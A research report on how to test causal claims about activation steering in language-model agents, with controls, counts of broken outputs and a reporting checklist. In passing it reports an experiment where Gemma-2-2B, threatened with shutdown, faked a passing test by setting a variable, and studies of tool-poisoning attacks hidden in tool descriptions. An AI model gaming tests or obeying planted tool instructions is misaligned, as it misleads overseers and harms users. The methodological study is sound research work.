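If a direction represents a tendency to delete files, adding it should raise deletions and subtracting it should lower them. General damage is more likely to have a similar effect whether the direction is added or subtracted. In the theory of steering strength described earlier, added prediction error grows with α² at low strengths, so +α and −α should add about the same error.

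A researcher can use this to split an effect in two. If f(α) is the action rate at strength α, then

directional part = [f(α) − f(−α)] / 2

symmetric part = [f(α) + f(−α)] / 2 − f(0)

In Walsh and Barkett's gambling experiment, the average wager rose at both +50 and −50. The directional part of the change is −2.3 francs and the symmetric part is 9.5 francs, so most of the change did not depend on the sign.

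*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that weak steering toward some concepts unexpectedly raised Gemma-2-2B's MMLU score. Reversing the sign of the steering eliminated some of these gains or turned them into losses, so weak disturbance alone does not explain those gains.

The test works only if the action rate has room to both rise and fall. If an agent deletes files in 2% of runs, that rate cannot fall much, so reversing the sign will seem to do nothing. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) addresses this by steering moral choices on neutral prompts and comparing each sign separately with the unsteered model.

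A reversed vector can also cause some of the same damage. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) identifies a small component of steering vectors, 1–5% of their squared length, that disrupts coherent control with either sign. Even when reversing the vector cleanly reverses the effect, this does not show what the direction represents. For example, a vector that changes the length of replies could also increase the number of deletions with one sign and reduce it with the other.

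### When opposite interventions have the same effect

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, describes opposite interventions that both raised cheating. Its author told Gemma-2-2B that it had failed seven attempts at a coding task and would be shut down if the eighth failed. The model could solve the task honestly or set a variable that faked a pass. Without steering, it cheated in 26% of runs.

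The author then picked a sparse-autoencoder feature that predicted cheating. Holding the feature at zero raised cheating by about 25 percentage points, and so did holding it at a high value. If more of this feature simply meant more cheating, holding it at zero should have reduced cheating. The author concludes that both interventions disrupted the model's deliberation.

The scoring formula supports this suspicion in general, because breakage alone moves the measured rate from p toward k, whichever intervention caused it. Two damaging interventions therefore tend to shift the result in the same direction. Unreadable output is a less plausible explanation here, though, because the judge counted cheating only if the model committed to the fake pass. If damage was the cause, it probably affected the model's reasoning and left the text readable.

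But a specific mechanism could also produce the same pattern. At its usual level, the feature may help the model weigh its options, so that too little or too much of it leads to cheating. Small changes around that level would help test this, as would equally large changes to unrelated features.

The experiment is also weak evidence about Gemma because it used one small model, and two judge models' labels of which replies were cheating matched only moderately (κ = 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written or edited by language models.

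Comparing only the negative and positive steering strengths can hide an effect they share. In one test of another direction, built from stories about authorized and unauthorized agents, cheating was 34% at the negative strength, 76% without steering and 66% at the positive strength. The post counts the 32-point increase from negative to positive as two-way control, but both strengths lowered cheating relative to no steering. The directional part is +16 points and the symmetric part is −26. A vector from a different set of stories gave 77%, 88% and 95% in the same order, which is much better evidence of control in both directions.

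### Another layer or another feature

Applying the same vector at another layer tests whether its effect depends on the layer. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies a direction that separates plus from minus signs in a model's arithmetic. Removing this direction at the layers the researchers had linked to writing the sign changed the sign in the model's output, while removing it at control layers had little effect.

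A null result at the wrong layer does not fully rule out damage. Activations may be larger there, which makes the same intervention relatively weaker. Models also absorb small disturbances more fully when more layers follow. Researchers should therefore report how much output the intervention broke at each layer.

Ablating an unrelated feature tests whether removing any meaningful direction would have the same effect. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, gave Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, prompts that contained a false statement. They selected 25 cases in which the model repeated the falsehood although they could detect the true answer in its activations. Ablating the direction for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 cases, while ablating a random direction or the direction for an unrelated word restored it in none. This is strong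 evidence against general damage, which would rarely produce the right answer by accident. Ablating the direction for the true word also restored none, but this control is less informative because removing that direction would be unlikely to help the model give the true answer.

The unrelated direction should come from the same procedure as the real one. *Echoes of Deeds* specifies a second direction built from stories that are favorable but not moral, applied at the same layers and tokens and at the same size as the first. This tests whether the model responds to pleasant content in general.

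Two features can be related even when the cosine between them is low. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that the cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in how steering one behavior changed another. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a control feature affects the action.

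Aamir and Bin Adil studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects, and used a direction that had failed validation as their control. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating a direction for giving in lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the direction had not predicted the behavior well enough to pass validation, the change was −2.1 points, and the interval included zero.

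They take this as evidence against general disturbance. But the two effects differ by only 2.7 points, with an uncertainty of about 5 points either way. A smaller model may also react differently to damage. Ablating an unrelated direction in the 7B model would be a better test.

### Tasks that should not change

Researchers can also apply the real vector to a task that the proposed mechanism does not involve. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a direction meant to reduce a model's tendency to agree with users. The model should still agree with correct statements of well-established fact, but steering cut that agreement by 20%. On some matters of opinion, it cut agreement by 92% for one side and 75% for the other. The researchers conclude that the direction suppressed agreement in general. Testing only false statements about facts would have missed this, because the model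 almost never agreed with them even without steering.

Damage can also look selective when one task is easier to disrupt than another. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) describes attempts to make models resist misleading peers while still accepting good corrections. On one set of science questions, steering Qwen2.5-32B separated these two behaviors only at extreme strengths, where accuracy fell in both cases.

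For an agent, the task that steering should leave unaffected needs an equally demanding tool call. If steering is meant to reduce deletions, that task could be copying a file, which requires a tool name and two paths. If the agent also stops copying files, the vector probably does not act on deletion specifically. Ordinary conversation would not test this, since a model can chat well and still fail to close a JSON object. Raj found that vectors that passed three protected benchmarks could still harm abilities those benchmarks did not cover.

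### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts can show how an action changed. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* studies attacks that hide malicious instructions in tool descriptions. Steering made Qwen3-8B more resistant, and the researchers read its output to see why. One vector often made the attack less prominent in the model's reasoning. Another, built from sparse-autoencoder features, often broke self-reinforcing reasoning loops. The defense rate alone would not distinguish either effect from a refusal.

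Labels need checking as well. Aamir and Bin Adil looked more closely at replies marked as abandoning an answer and found that 50–99% were reactions to how the user had objected. In the LessWrong experiment, steering cut fixation on the goal from 93% of replies to 0% according to one judge model's labels, but another's put it at 100% with and without steering. Davide and Collovà reduced the risk of biased labels by having two people rate the replies blind. Even then, a transcript contains only the model's text, not the internal cause of that text, so it is better for detecting damage than for proving a mechanism.

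### Any change or the intended change

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, published in October 2026, shows why a study needs both a random direction and a specific target. Its agent, gpt-oss-20b, had four possible moves on a small grid. The researchers steered the last 12 tokens of its reasoning toward a target move, then forced it to choose. The agent made the target move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of equal size, so there was no sign that the steering direction controlled the choice.

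If a disturbance changed the move at random, about a third of the changes would produce the intended move. In the transplants described earlier, 83% did. The researchers treat skipping part of a layer, which had no intended target, as a control for disruption.

The activations may still play a role even though steering failed. A different strength or layer might have worked, and the researchers had no steering direction known to work in this model. They did show that the forced choice could change when they added a sentence recommending the agent's second choice. This switched the choice in 62.5% of cases where the agent was at least 95% confident, and in every case where its confidence was below 70%.

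### Corrected, misdirected and corrupted decisions

Li and Li (September 2026) look further at which decision a model switches to when steering changes its choice. Their paper, *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, introduces SAKIKO, a procedure for testing whether steering repairs an agent's decisions about tools. On the main benchmark, the model can call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline.

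Li and Li group errors by the correct action and the one the model chose, such as calling a tool when it should decline. They train a probe, called a router, to recognize each kind of error from the activations. If the router flags a request, they rerun the model with an added vector meant to correct that error. They do not steer the other requests.

They then sort the results into five outcomes. For Phi-3.5-mini, the router flagged 293 decisions:

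| Before steering | Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Error kept | 47 |
| Wrong | Right action reached | 107 |
| Wrong | Another wrong action reached | 46 |
| Right | Correct decision kept | 41 |
| Right | Correct decision corrupted | 52 |

Steering corrected 107 errors and corrupted 52 of the 93 correct decisions it touched, for a net gain of 55. This net figure does not show that more than half of those correct decisions were corrupted, and it leaves out the 46 errors that became different errors.

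The same change in behavior can correct an error, replace one error with another, or corrupt a correct decision, depending on the request. Suppose steering makes the model ask for details instead of searching for flights. If the user left out the departure city, this corrects an error. If no available tool can answer the request, the model should have declined, so one error has replaced another. If the request was already complete, steering has corrupted a correct decision.

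Random and reversed vectors gave very different results across models:

| Model | Real direction | Random directions | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | +55 | +14 | +14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +79 | +25.2 on average, +50 at most | +16 |
| Mistral-7B | +12 | +29 on average | +19 |

For Phi-3.5, applying the vector at another layer gave +3, and using a vector for a different kind of error gave −17. The real direction therefore had an effect that these controls did not, though it also caused a lot of harm.

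A random vector can produce a net gain because the router flags more wrong decisions than right ones. If a disturbance changed all 293 flagged decisions in Phi-3.5 and fixed half of the errors, it would fix 100 decisions and corrupt 93 correct ones, for a net gain of 7. Net gains should therefore be compared with those from random vectors rather than with zero.

This matters most for Mistral-7B, where the gain was +12 but 17 of 20 random directions did at least as well (p = 18/21, or 0.86). Li and Li conclude that there is not enough evidence that the direction caused the improvement. They add that the method for finding the direction may have been at fault, so another direction might still work.

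They also tested whether steering simply makes the model call tools more or less often, an explanation that random vectors do not address. On a second benchmark, they used steering to correct unnecessary calls in one set of requests and missed calls in another. Both sets improved, with average net gains of 8.6 and 13.0, which a single shift in the tendency to call tools could not produce.

### The rule for admitting a repair claim

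For three further models, Li and Li fixed the vectors, strengths and rule before they opened the test data. They studied one error, calling a tool when the model should decline, and compared each vector with 59 random ones. A claim of repair had to meet ten conditions:

- Three concern the experiment itself. The test must contain at least 30 errors of the chosen kind, a run at zero strength must reproduce the baseline exactly, and there must be no technical failure.
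- One requires the real direction to beat the random ones with p ≤ 0.05.
- Four require more errors to reach the right action than another wrong one. Li and Li express this in two ways and apply both to the estimate and to the lower end of its 95% interval.
- Two require steering to corrupt no more than 5% of correct decisions, again for both the estimate and the unfavorable end of its interval.

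Meeting all ten leads to "admit", and missing any one leads to "decline".

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the test | 87 | 124 | 96 |
| Right action reached | 38 | 37 | 17 |
| Another wrong action reached | 14 | 27 | 10 |
| Difference as a share of all errors (95% interval) | 27.6% (11.5 to 42.5) | 8.1% (−4.8 to 20.2) | 7.3% (−3.1 to 17.7) |
| Correct decisions corrupted, of those touched | 0 of 6 | 1 of 50 | 1 of 11 |
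| Most errors corrected by any random direction | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Verdict | Admit | Decline | Decline |

The two Qwen models had almost the same total net gain, +40 and +39, but only one passed. A decline means the evidence is insufficient, so steering may still work.

The weakest part of the rule is its limit on corrupted decisions, because the rate is calculated over all correct decisions, including those the router never flagged. In Qwen3-8B, only 6 of the 211 correct decisions were steered, so finding no corruption is compatible with a true rate as high as 39% among steered decisions. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take at least 59 steered decisions with no corruption. Li and Li acknowledge that Qwen3-8B would fail such a requirement. Steering it without the router corrupted 29 of 176 correct decisions, and the net gain on the chosen error fell from +38 to +13.

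In these three models, the random directions corrected very few errors, and reversing the real direction changed at most one decision. That is good evidence that the direction matters, but controls that barely affect the model cannot show what an equally damaging intervention would do.

In another control, Li and Li left Qwen3-8B's activations unchanged and added fixed amounts to the scores of the possible actions. This produced 37 correct actions, compared with 38 from steering. It turned more errors into a different wrong action (21, against 14 with steering), but that difference was not statistically significant. A simple bias in the final scores may therefore achieve much of what steering does.

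None of these experiments can detect a malformed tool call. Li and Li use a forced readout, which takes the most probable of four complete, prewritten responses as the model's decision. Their label "broken" means that a correct decision became wrong, not that the output was unreadable. They let an unsteered model write freely on another benchmark, and 7.25% of its 800 replies were unparseable. They dropped that benchmark before steering because it contained too few errors of any one kind. They did not test whether the steered Qwen3-8B could still write the tool calls it chose.

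## What to report with a causal claim about an agent's actions

Li and Li wrote their admission rule for their own experiments, and interpretability has no binding reporting standard that would require other researchers to adopt it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, list several calls for more rigor and conclude that the field still lacks a widely accepted, consistently enforced approach.

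The proposal closest to a formal requirement comes from Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*. They want the main machine-learning conferences to add five demands to their submission checklists. A paper that makes a causal claim would have to:

- say in the abstract whether its claim is causal or only about an association
- name its identification strategy, meaning the reasoning that leads from the data to a cause
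- list the assumptions behind that reasoning in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
- give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible counterexample for each core assumption
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed

Lin and Liu's list of assumptions includes "metric sufficiency", which requires the measured behavior to reflect the property of interest. A deletion rate that counts broken runs as "no deletion" violates this assumption. But Lin and Liu do not mention unreadable output, and an author could meet all five of their demands without publishing a validity rate.

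Lin and Liu also audited existing papers for a section on identification assumptions. One coder searched ten papers and found no such section. Two coders found none in a sample of 30, but they worked from titles, abstracts and basic details, where such a section would rarely appear. The smaller audit is therefore better evidence, although Lin and Liu chose its papers by hand.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a three-stage pipeline called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Researchers first register a prediction and test it blind on new models. They then intervene, with controls and several doses, and report effect sizes and confounds. Finally, they test whether the claim holds under new conditions without retuning. In Bugaud's trial on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed thresholds set in advance. Broken output would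 count as a confound under this scheme, but the abstract does not mention it.

Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn them into guidelines. Under their sample guidelines, researchers would provide their intervention settings, thresholds, data and code, and test steering on varied benchmarks. None of the samples covers invalid output, and one could hide it. In an imagined audit of a medical model, the auditors fault a study for measuring only the probability of the label "urgent", and compare the scores of "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead. In an agent, that comparison could hide invalid output, as a forced readout can.

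### Two models from clinical trials

Medical researchers have dealt with interrupted measurements for decades. Many medical journals require reports of randomized trials to follow a standard called CONSORT, which includes a flow diagram. The diagram shows how many people the researchers assessed, excluded, and assigned to each treatment, and how many in each group received the treatment, dropped out, and were included in the final analysis. It also gives the reasons for exclusions and dropouts. Readers can see at once whether one group lost more people than the other.

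For a steered agent, the diagram would start with the models and test items the researchers considered. For each condition and strength, it would then list the number of runs started, runs in which steering began, invalid runs of each kind, and runs used to calculate the final rate. The second count would have revealed the 23 GPT-OSS runs that steering never reached in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*.

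Ke and colleagues report similar counts for the data behind one of their detectors of bad tool calls. Qwen3-1.7B produced 33,136 responses from three sources, of which 32,851 contained a parseable call and 15,465 remained in the final data. Parse failures removed less than 1% of the responses, but later filtering removed more than half of the rest, so a parse rate alone would not have shown most of the losses.

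Outcome counts can also add up to the total while including broken outputs. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 4,000 arithmetic questions by whether the model needed a tool and whether it called one. The four groups add up to 4,000 for every model, but the only outcomes are "called" and "not called", so any garbled call must have been counted as one or the other.

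The flow diagram should also include excluded models. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that ask a clarifying question when the request is already clear. The researchers considered 13 model families and kept five. Their appendix lists three that they excluded for breaking the reply format, in 20%, 87% and 100% of replies, so their results apply only to models that can follow the format. In the main text, they count two such models instead of three. They would probably have noticed the mismatch if they had drawn a flow diagram.

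The other model from medicine is the estimand, a precise definition of the effect a study is meant to estimate. The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes shared guidelines for drug trials, set out a framework for estimands in its 2019 document E9(R1). Under this framework, researchers define the treatment, the population, the outcome and the summary of the comparison before the trial. They must also say how they will handle intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. A patient's death is an intercurrent event in a drug trial, as is a malformed tool call in an agent experiment. Lost medical records and deleted log files are only missing data.

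E9(R1) describes five strategies, and each answers a different question about a steered agent:

| Strategy | Question | Treatment of a broken run |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | What happens to the files when someone steers the agent? | Use the final state of the files, whatever went wrong |
| Composite | Does the agent finish the task without deleting anything? | Count it as a failure |
| Hypothetical | What would the agent do if its calls always parsed? | Repair the call or estimate the choice, and state the assumptions |
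| Principal stratum | Does steering change the choice on tasks where the agent can act either way? | Compare only always-valid items |
| While on treatment | What does the agent do before its output breaks? | Count actions up to that point, per valid turn |

Scoring a broken run as "no deletion" is correct under the first strategy if the files survived, but that score doesn't measure the agent's choices. The hypothetical strategy works only when the damage leaves the intended call readable, such as when the last brace is missing.

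In interpretability, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) comes closest to this idea. Its method first defines the reported quantity as a causal estimand, the expected value of a score with fixed limits. To apply this definition to an agent, a researcher would have to choose a score for a broken run.

### What eight studies report

The table below describes a sample of eight agent-steering studies from 2026 with enough published detail to compare. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which this report has not yet discussed, builds steering vectors from an agent's past successes and failures to help it with new tasks.

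| Study | Information about broken output | How a broken run affects the main score | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavattari and colleagues | Share of well-formed actions in steered Qwen; invalid rates of excluded models | No effect, because the score compares two opening tokens; full replies are a separate check | 24 to 81 needless questions per model |
| *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* | Failures at each strength | Counts as not adopting the false result | All 100 runs, including those steering never reached |
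| Pinto | Coherent runs at each dose | Drops out | Coherent runs only |
| Yap | Runs without a tool call in each condition | Counts as autonomous if it contains no question | All 50 scenarios |
| *Agent MechSuits* | Share of collapsed outputs | Can count as safe | All judged outputs |
| Chen and colleagues | A description of where malformed calls and invalid tool names appear | Counts as a call if the opening marker is present | 200 questions from each of three datasets |
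| *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* | Kinds of failure, without a count of malformed output | Counts as a failed switch unless the right tool name appears | All steering trials |
| Zhao and colleagues | Main results give only success rates and rewards | Lowers the score unless the agent recovers | All test tasks |

Five of the eight studies give some figure for broken output. But in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yap's study, and *Agent MechSuits*, a broken run can count toward the claimed effect. In the last two studies in the table, broken output mostly counts against the claimed effect, so their positive results are harder to attribute to damage.

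The tool-switching study gives no count of malformed outputs, on the grounds that generation stopped at a fixed token limit, which can cut a JSON object short for reasons unrelated to steering. The concern is fair, but unsteered runs with the same limit would show how often the limit cuts outputs short. The researchers did inspect 90 steered outputs on one set of tools, and all ten failures named a real tool from the list.

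*Agent MechSuits*, Pinto, and Zavattari and colleagues all compare their direction with random ones. Zavattari and colleagues' results show why a report should also state how strongly the random directions were applied. Their method moves the activation along a direction to a chosen position. On Qwen2.5-3B, this turned 97% of the agent's needless questions into actions, while random directions changed none. But they applied the real direction at the stronger of two doses and the random directions at the milder one. At the milder dose, the real direction changed only 15 of 74 questions.

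Even that comparison is uneven, because the milder dose barely moves the activation along a random direction. This dose sets the activation to its average in cases where the model acted, and along a random direction that average is nearly the same for questions and actions. The transcripts are better evidence against general damage. At the stronger dose, 99% of Qwen's replies were well-formed actions and 95% named the correct item out of three, which would be rare if the output were broken. Zavattari and colleagues have released their episode logs, so others can check these figures.

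### A checklist and a worked example

Suppose a researcher believes that steering along a certain direction makes a file-tidying agent less willing to delete files. The researcher prepares 200 folders and runs the agent on each at four steering strengths, with deterministic decoding, restoring the files between runs. A run is valid if the agent deletes a file or finishes without deleting one, but a refusal is invalid. The harness uses a strict JSON parser, allows no retries and ends the run at the first output it can't parse.

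The invented results are:

| | Strength 0 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Refusals | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Loops | 0 | 0 | 3 | 31 |
| Cut off | 1 | 1 | 4 | 22 |
| Incoherent | 0 | 0 | 2 | 38 |
| Malformed calls | 2 | 3 | 9 | 25 |
| Valid runs | 196 (98%) | 194 (97%) | 176 (88%) | 70 (35%) |
| Valid runs with a deletion | 98 | 78 | 53 | 7 |
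| Deletion rate if broken runs count as "no deletion" | 49% | 39% | 26.5% | 3.5% |
| Deletion rate if broken runs count as "deletion" | 51% | 42% | 38.5% | 68.5% |
| Possible effect over all folders, in points | | −12 to −7 | −24.5 to −10.5 | −47.5 to +19.5 |

At strength 8, steering seems to either prevent or cause deletions, depending on the scoring rule, but at strength 4 the deletion rate falls under every possible scoring rule.

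The researcher also compares strengths 0 and 4 folder by folder. On the 174 folders where the output is valid at both strengths, steering prevents 36 deletions and causes 4, so deletions fall from 84 to 52, a drop of 18 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 25). Steering breaks the output on another 22 folders. The unsteered agent deleted a file in 14 of these (64%), compared with 48% of the 174, so the 18-point drop may not apply to them.

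The checklist for this experiment would look like this:

| What to report | Why | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The measured action and what counts as valid, fixed in advance | Changing the definition afterwards can create an effect | Any deletion before the agent finishes; refusals are invalid |
| Parser, retries and length limits | The same text can become an action, a delay or nothing | Strict JSON; no retries; 2,000 tokens per reply; the first unreadable output ends the run |
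| Counts from started runs to scored actions, by condition, strength and kind of breakage | Totals show the size of the loss, and kinds suggest its cause | The table of results above |
| Results under at least two scoring rules, with the full possible range | One rule can hide how much the result depends on broken runs | −22.5 or −12.5 points at strength 4; possible range −24.5 to −10.5 |
| A comparison on the same items | The valid runs may otherwise come from different tasks | 84 and 52 deletions on 174 folders |
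| How the researcher chose the strength | Picking the largest result exaggerates it | The highest strength with at least 85% valid runs on 50 other folders |
| Controls that break as much output, and a task that should not change | These test whether damage or a general effect explains the result | 19 random directions with about 88% valid runs changed deletions by −5 to +4 points; on 100 copying tasks, copies fell from 96 to 87, and all nine losses were broken calls |
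| Raw outputs and a repeat of the unsteered runs | Others can find parser errors, and the repeat measures chance variation | All 800 transcripts; validity changed on 1 of 200 folders in the repeat |
| The exact claim | Readers need to know which tasks and settings it covers | See below |

These results support this claim: "In this model and harness, adding this direction at strength 4 makes the agent delete files less often. The deletion rate drops by 18 points on folders where the agent's output is valid both with and without steering, and by between 10.5 and 24.5 points across all 200 test folders." The results do not show that the direction represents caution in general, or that the agent makes safer choices at strength 8.

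Repeating the unsteered runs can expose serious errors. With one of Zavattari and colleagues' models, the harness did not stop generation when the model ended its turn, so the label for the next speaker became part of the reply, turning "ACTION: d1" into "ACTION: d1user". The parser misread the original model's replies, which made every modified version look better by comparison. The researchers found the bug because the original model's score did not match its behavior during data collection.

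Deciding the rules in advance is more convincing if others can verify the date. Zavattari and colleagues wrote their predictions in their own notes before seeing the results. They do not call this preregistration, and they acknowledge that readers have only their word for it. A dated public file would solve this with almost no effort.

### Claims that an intervention is useful

A developer may only want to know whether steering improves an agent. Lan and colleagues discuss the view that practical success is sufficient evidence, and answer that someone still has to define success. To support a claim that steering is useful, the definition should count broken runs as failures, because a user gets nothing from them. The tests should also use the harness the agent will have in practice, including its retries. An experiment on mechanism may instead turn retries off to see the first attempt.

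A claim about mechanism needs controls such as random directions, while a claim of usefulness needs a comparison with the best simple alternative, such as a prompt. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, prompts that told the agent to verify results reduced its reliance on false results for all three kinds of tool and largely preserved accuracy, while the effect of steering depended on the model and the steering strength. When Zavattari and colleagues tried to stop Qwen from asking needless questions, steering worked better than prompting. A prompt against unnecessary questions made a simulated supervisor step in more often in all three repetitions. Steering only when probes indicated a needless question cut total failures from 91, 86 and 95 per 200 tasks to 24, 17 and 16.

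The steered agent also acted on ambiguous requests slightly more often, for example in 11 cases instead of 8 out of about 100 in one repetition. Acting on an ambiguous request can do more harm than asking a needless question, so the total number of mistakes is not enough to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

An intervention can be useful even if the proposed explanation is wrong. On gemma-2-2b, Zavattari and colleagues tested a control direction built from instructions to always ask or never ask. It reduced the supervisor's workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the direction they had linked to the agent's decision. This makes the control direction the better choice for a developer, but it also weakens the evidence that the other direction has a special role in the decision.

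Zhao and colleagues' steering raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four benchmarks from 30.63 to 36.32. Written workflows alone scored 37.90, and the two together scored 41.89, so steering seems useful as an addition to workflows. But some of the steering vectors come from contrasting effective steps with steps that repeated a command or caused an error, including format errors. The gain may therefore come partly from fewer malformed actions, which would help users but would not show that the vectors carry knowledge of the task.

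In the same study, a comparison method that adds one fixed vector lowered the same model's score in a simulated web shop from 46.25 to 20.66. The drop is enough reason not to use the method there, but to explain it, a researcher would need to know whether the agent bought worse products or stopped producing valid actions.

### Objections

The most practical objection is the amount of compute required. The counts need no extra runs, because the harness already has the data, but the controls do. In the example, the main experiment takes 800 runs, and testing 19 random directions on all 200 folders adds 3,800, plus the runs needed to match their validity rates. A researcher without the compute for this can still publish the counts and the possible range, and claim that steering reduced deletions in this setting, but the evidence would not support a claim that this particular direction was responsible.

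An 18-point drop can also suggest false precision, because it describes only one model, one parser and one set of folders. Sorting broken runs into kinds requires judgment, and raters can disagree. Lin and Liu's two coders agreed on only 57% of papers when they judged how fully the assumptions had been disclosed. The number of valid runs is more reliable, because the parser and written rules determine it. A second rater and the raw text would let others check the labels for kinds of breakage. Publishing the possible range also helps, since it shows how little a single rate may establish.

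Some researchers may find the checklist too strict for early work. Lan and colleagues consider a similar objection to guidelines in general, and propose minimal rules that the field can revise. Lin and Liu limit their demands to papers that use causal language. The same limit would work here, with the controls required only when researchers claim to know why an agent's actions changed. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, steer agents toward internal directions associated with success, and describe the resulting gain in accuracy as preliminary. For preliminary results like this, a count of started, valid and successful runs would be enough.

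Lin and Liu also discuss the risk that authors will fill in such sections mechanically. A table of counts is harder to fill with empty phrases than a statement of assumptions, and readers can check it against the transcripts. A badly designed experiment can still have a complete and correct table, so reviewers would have to judge the design separately.
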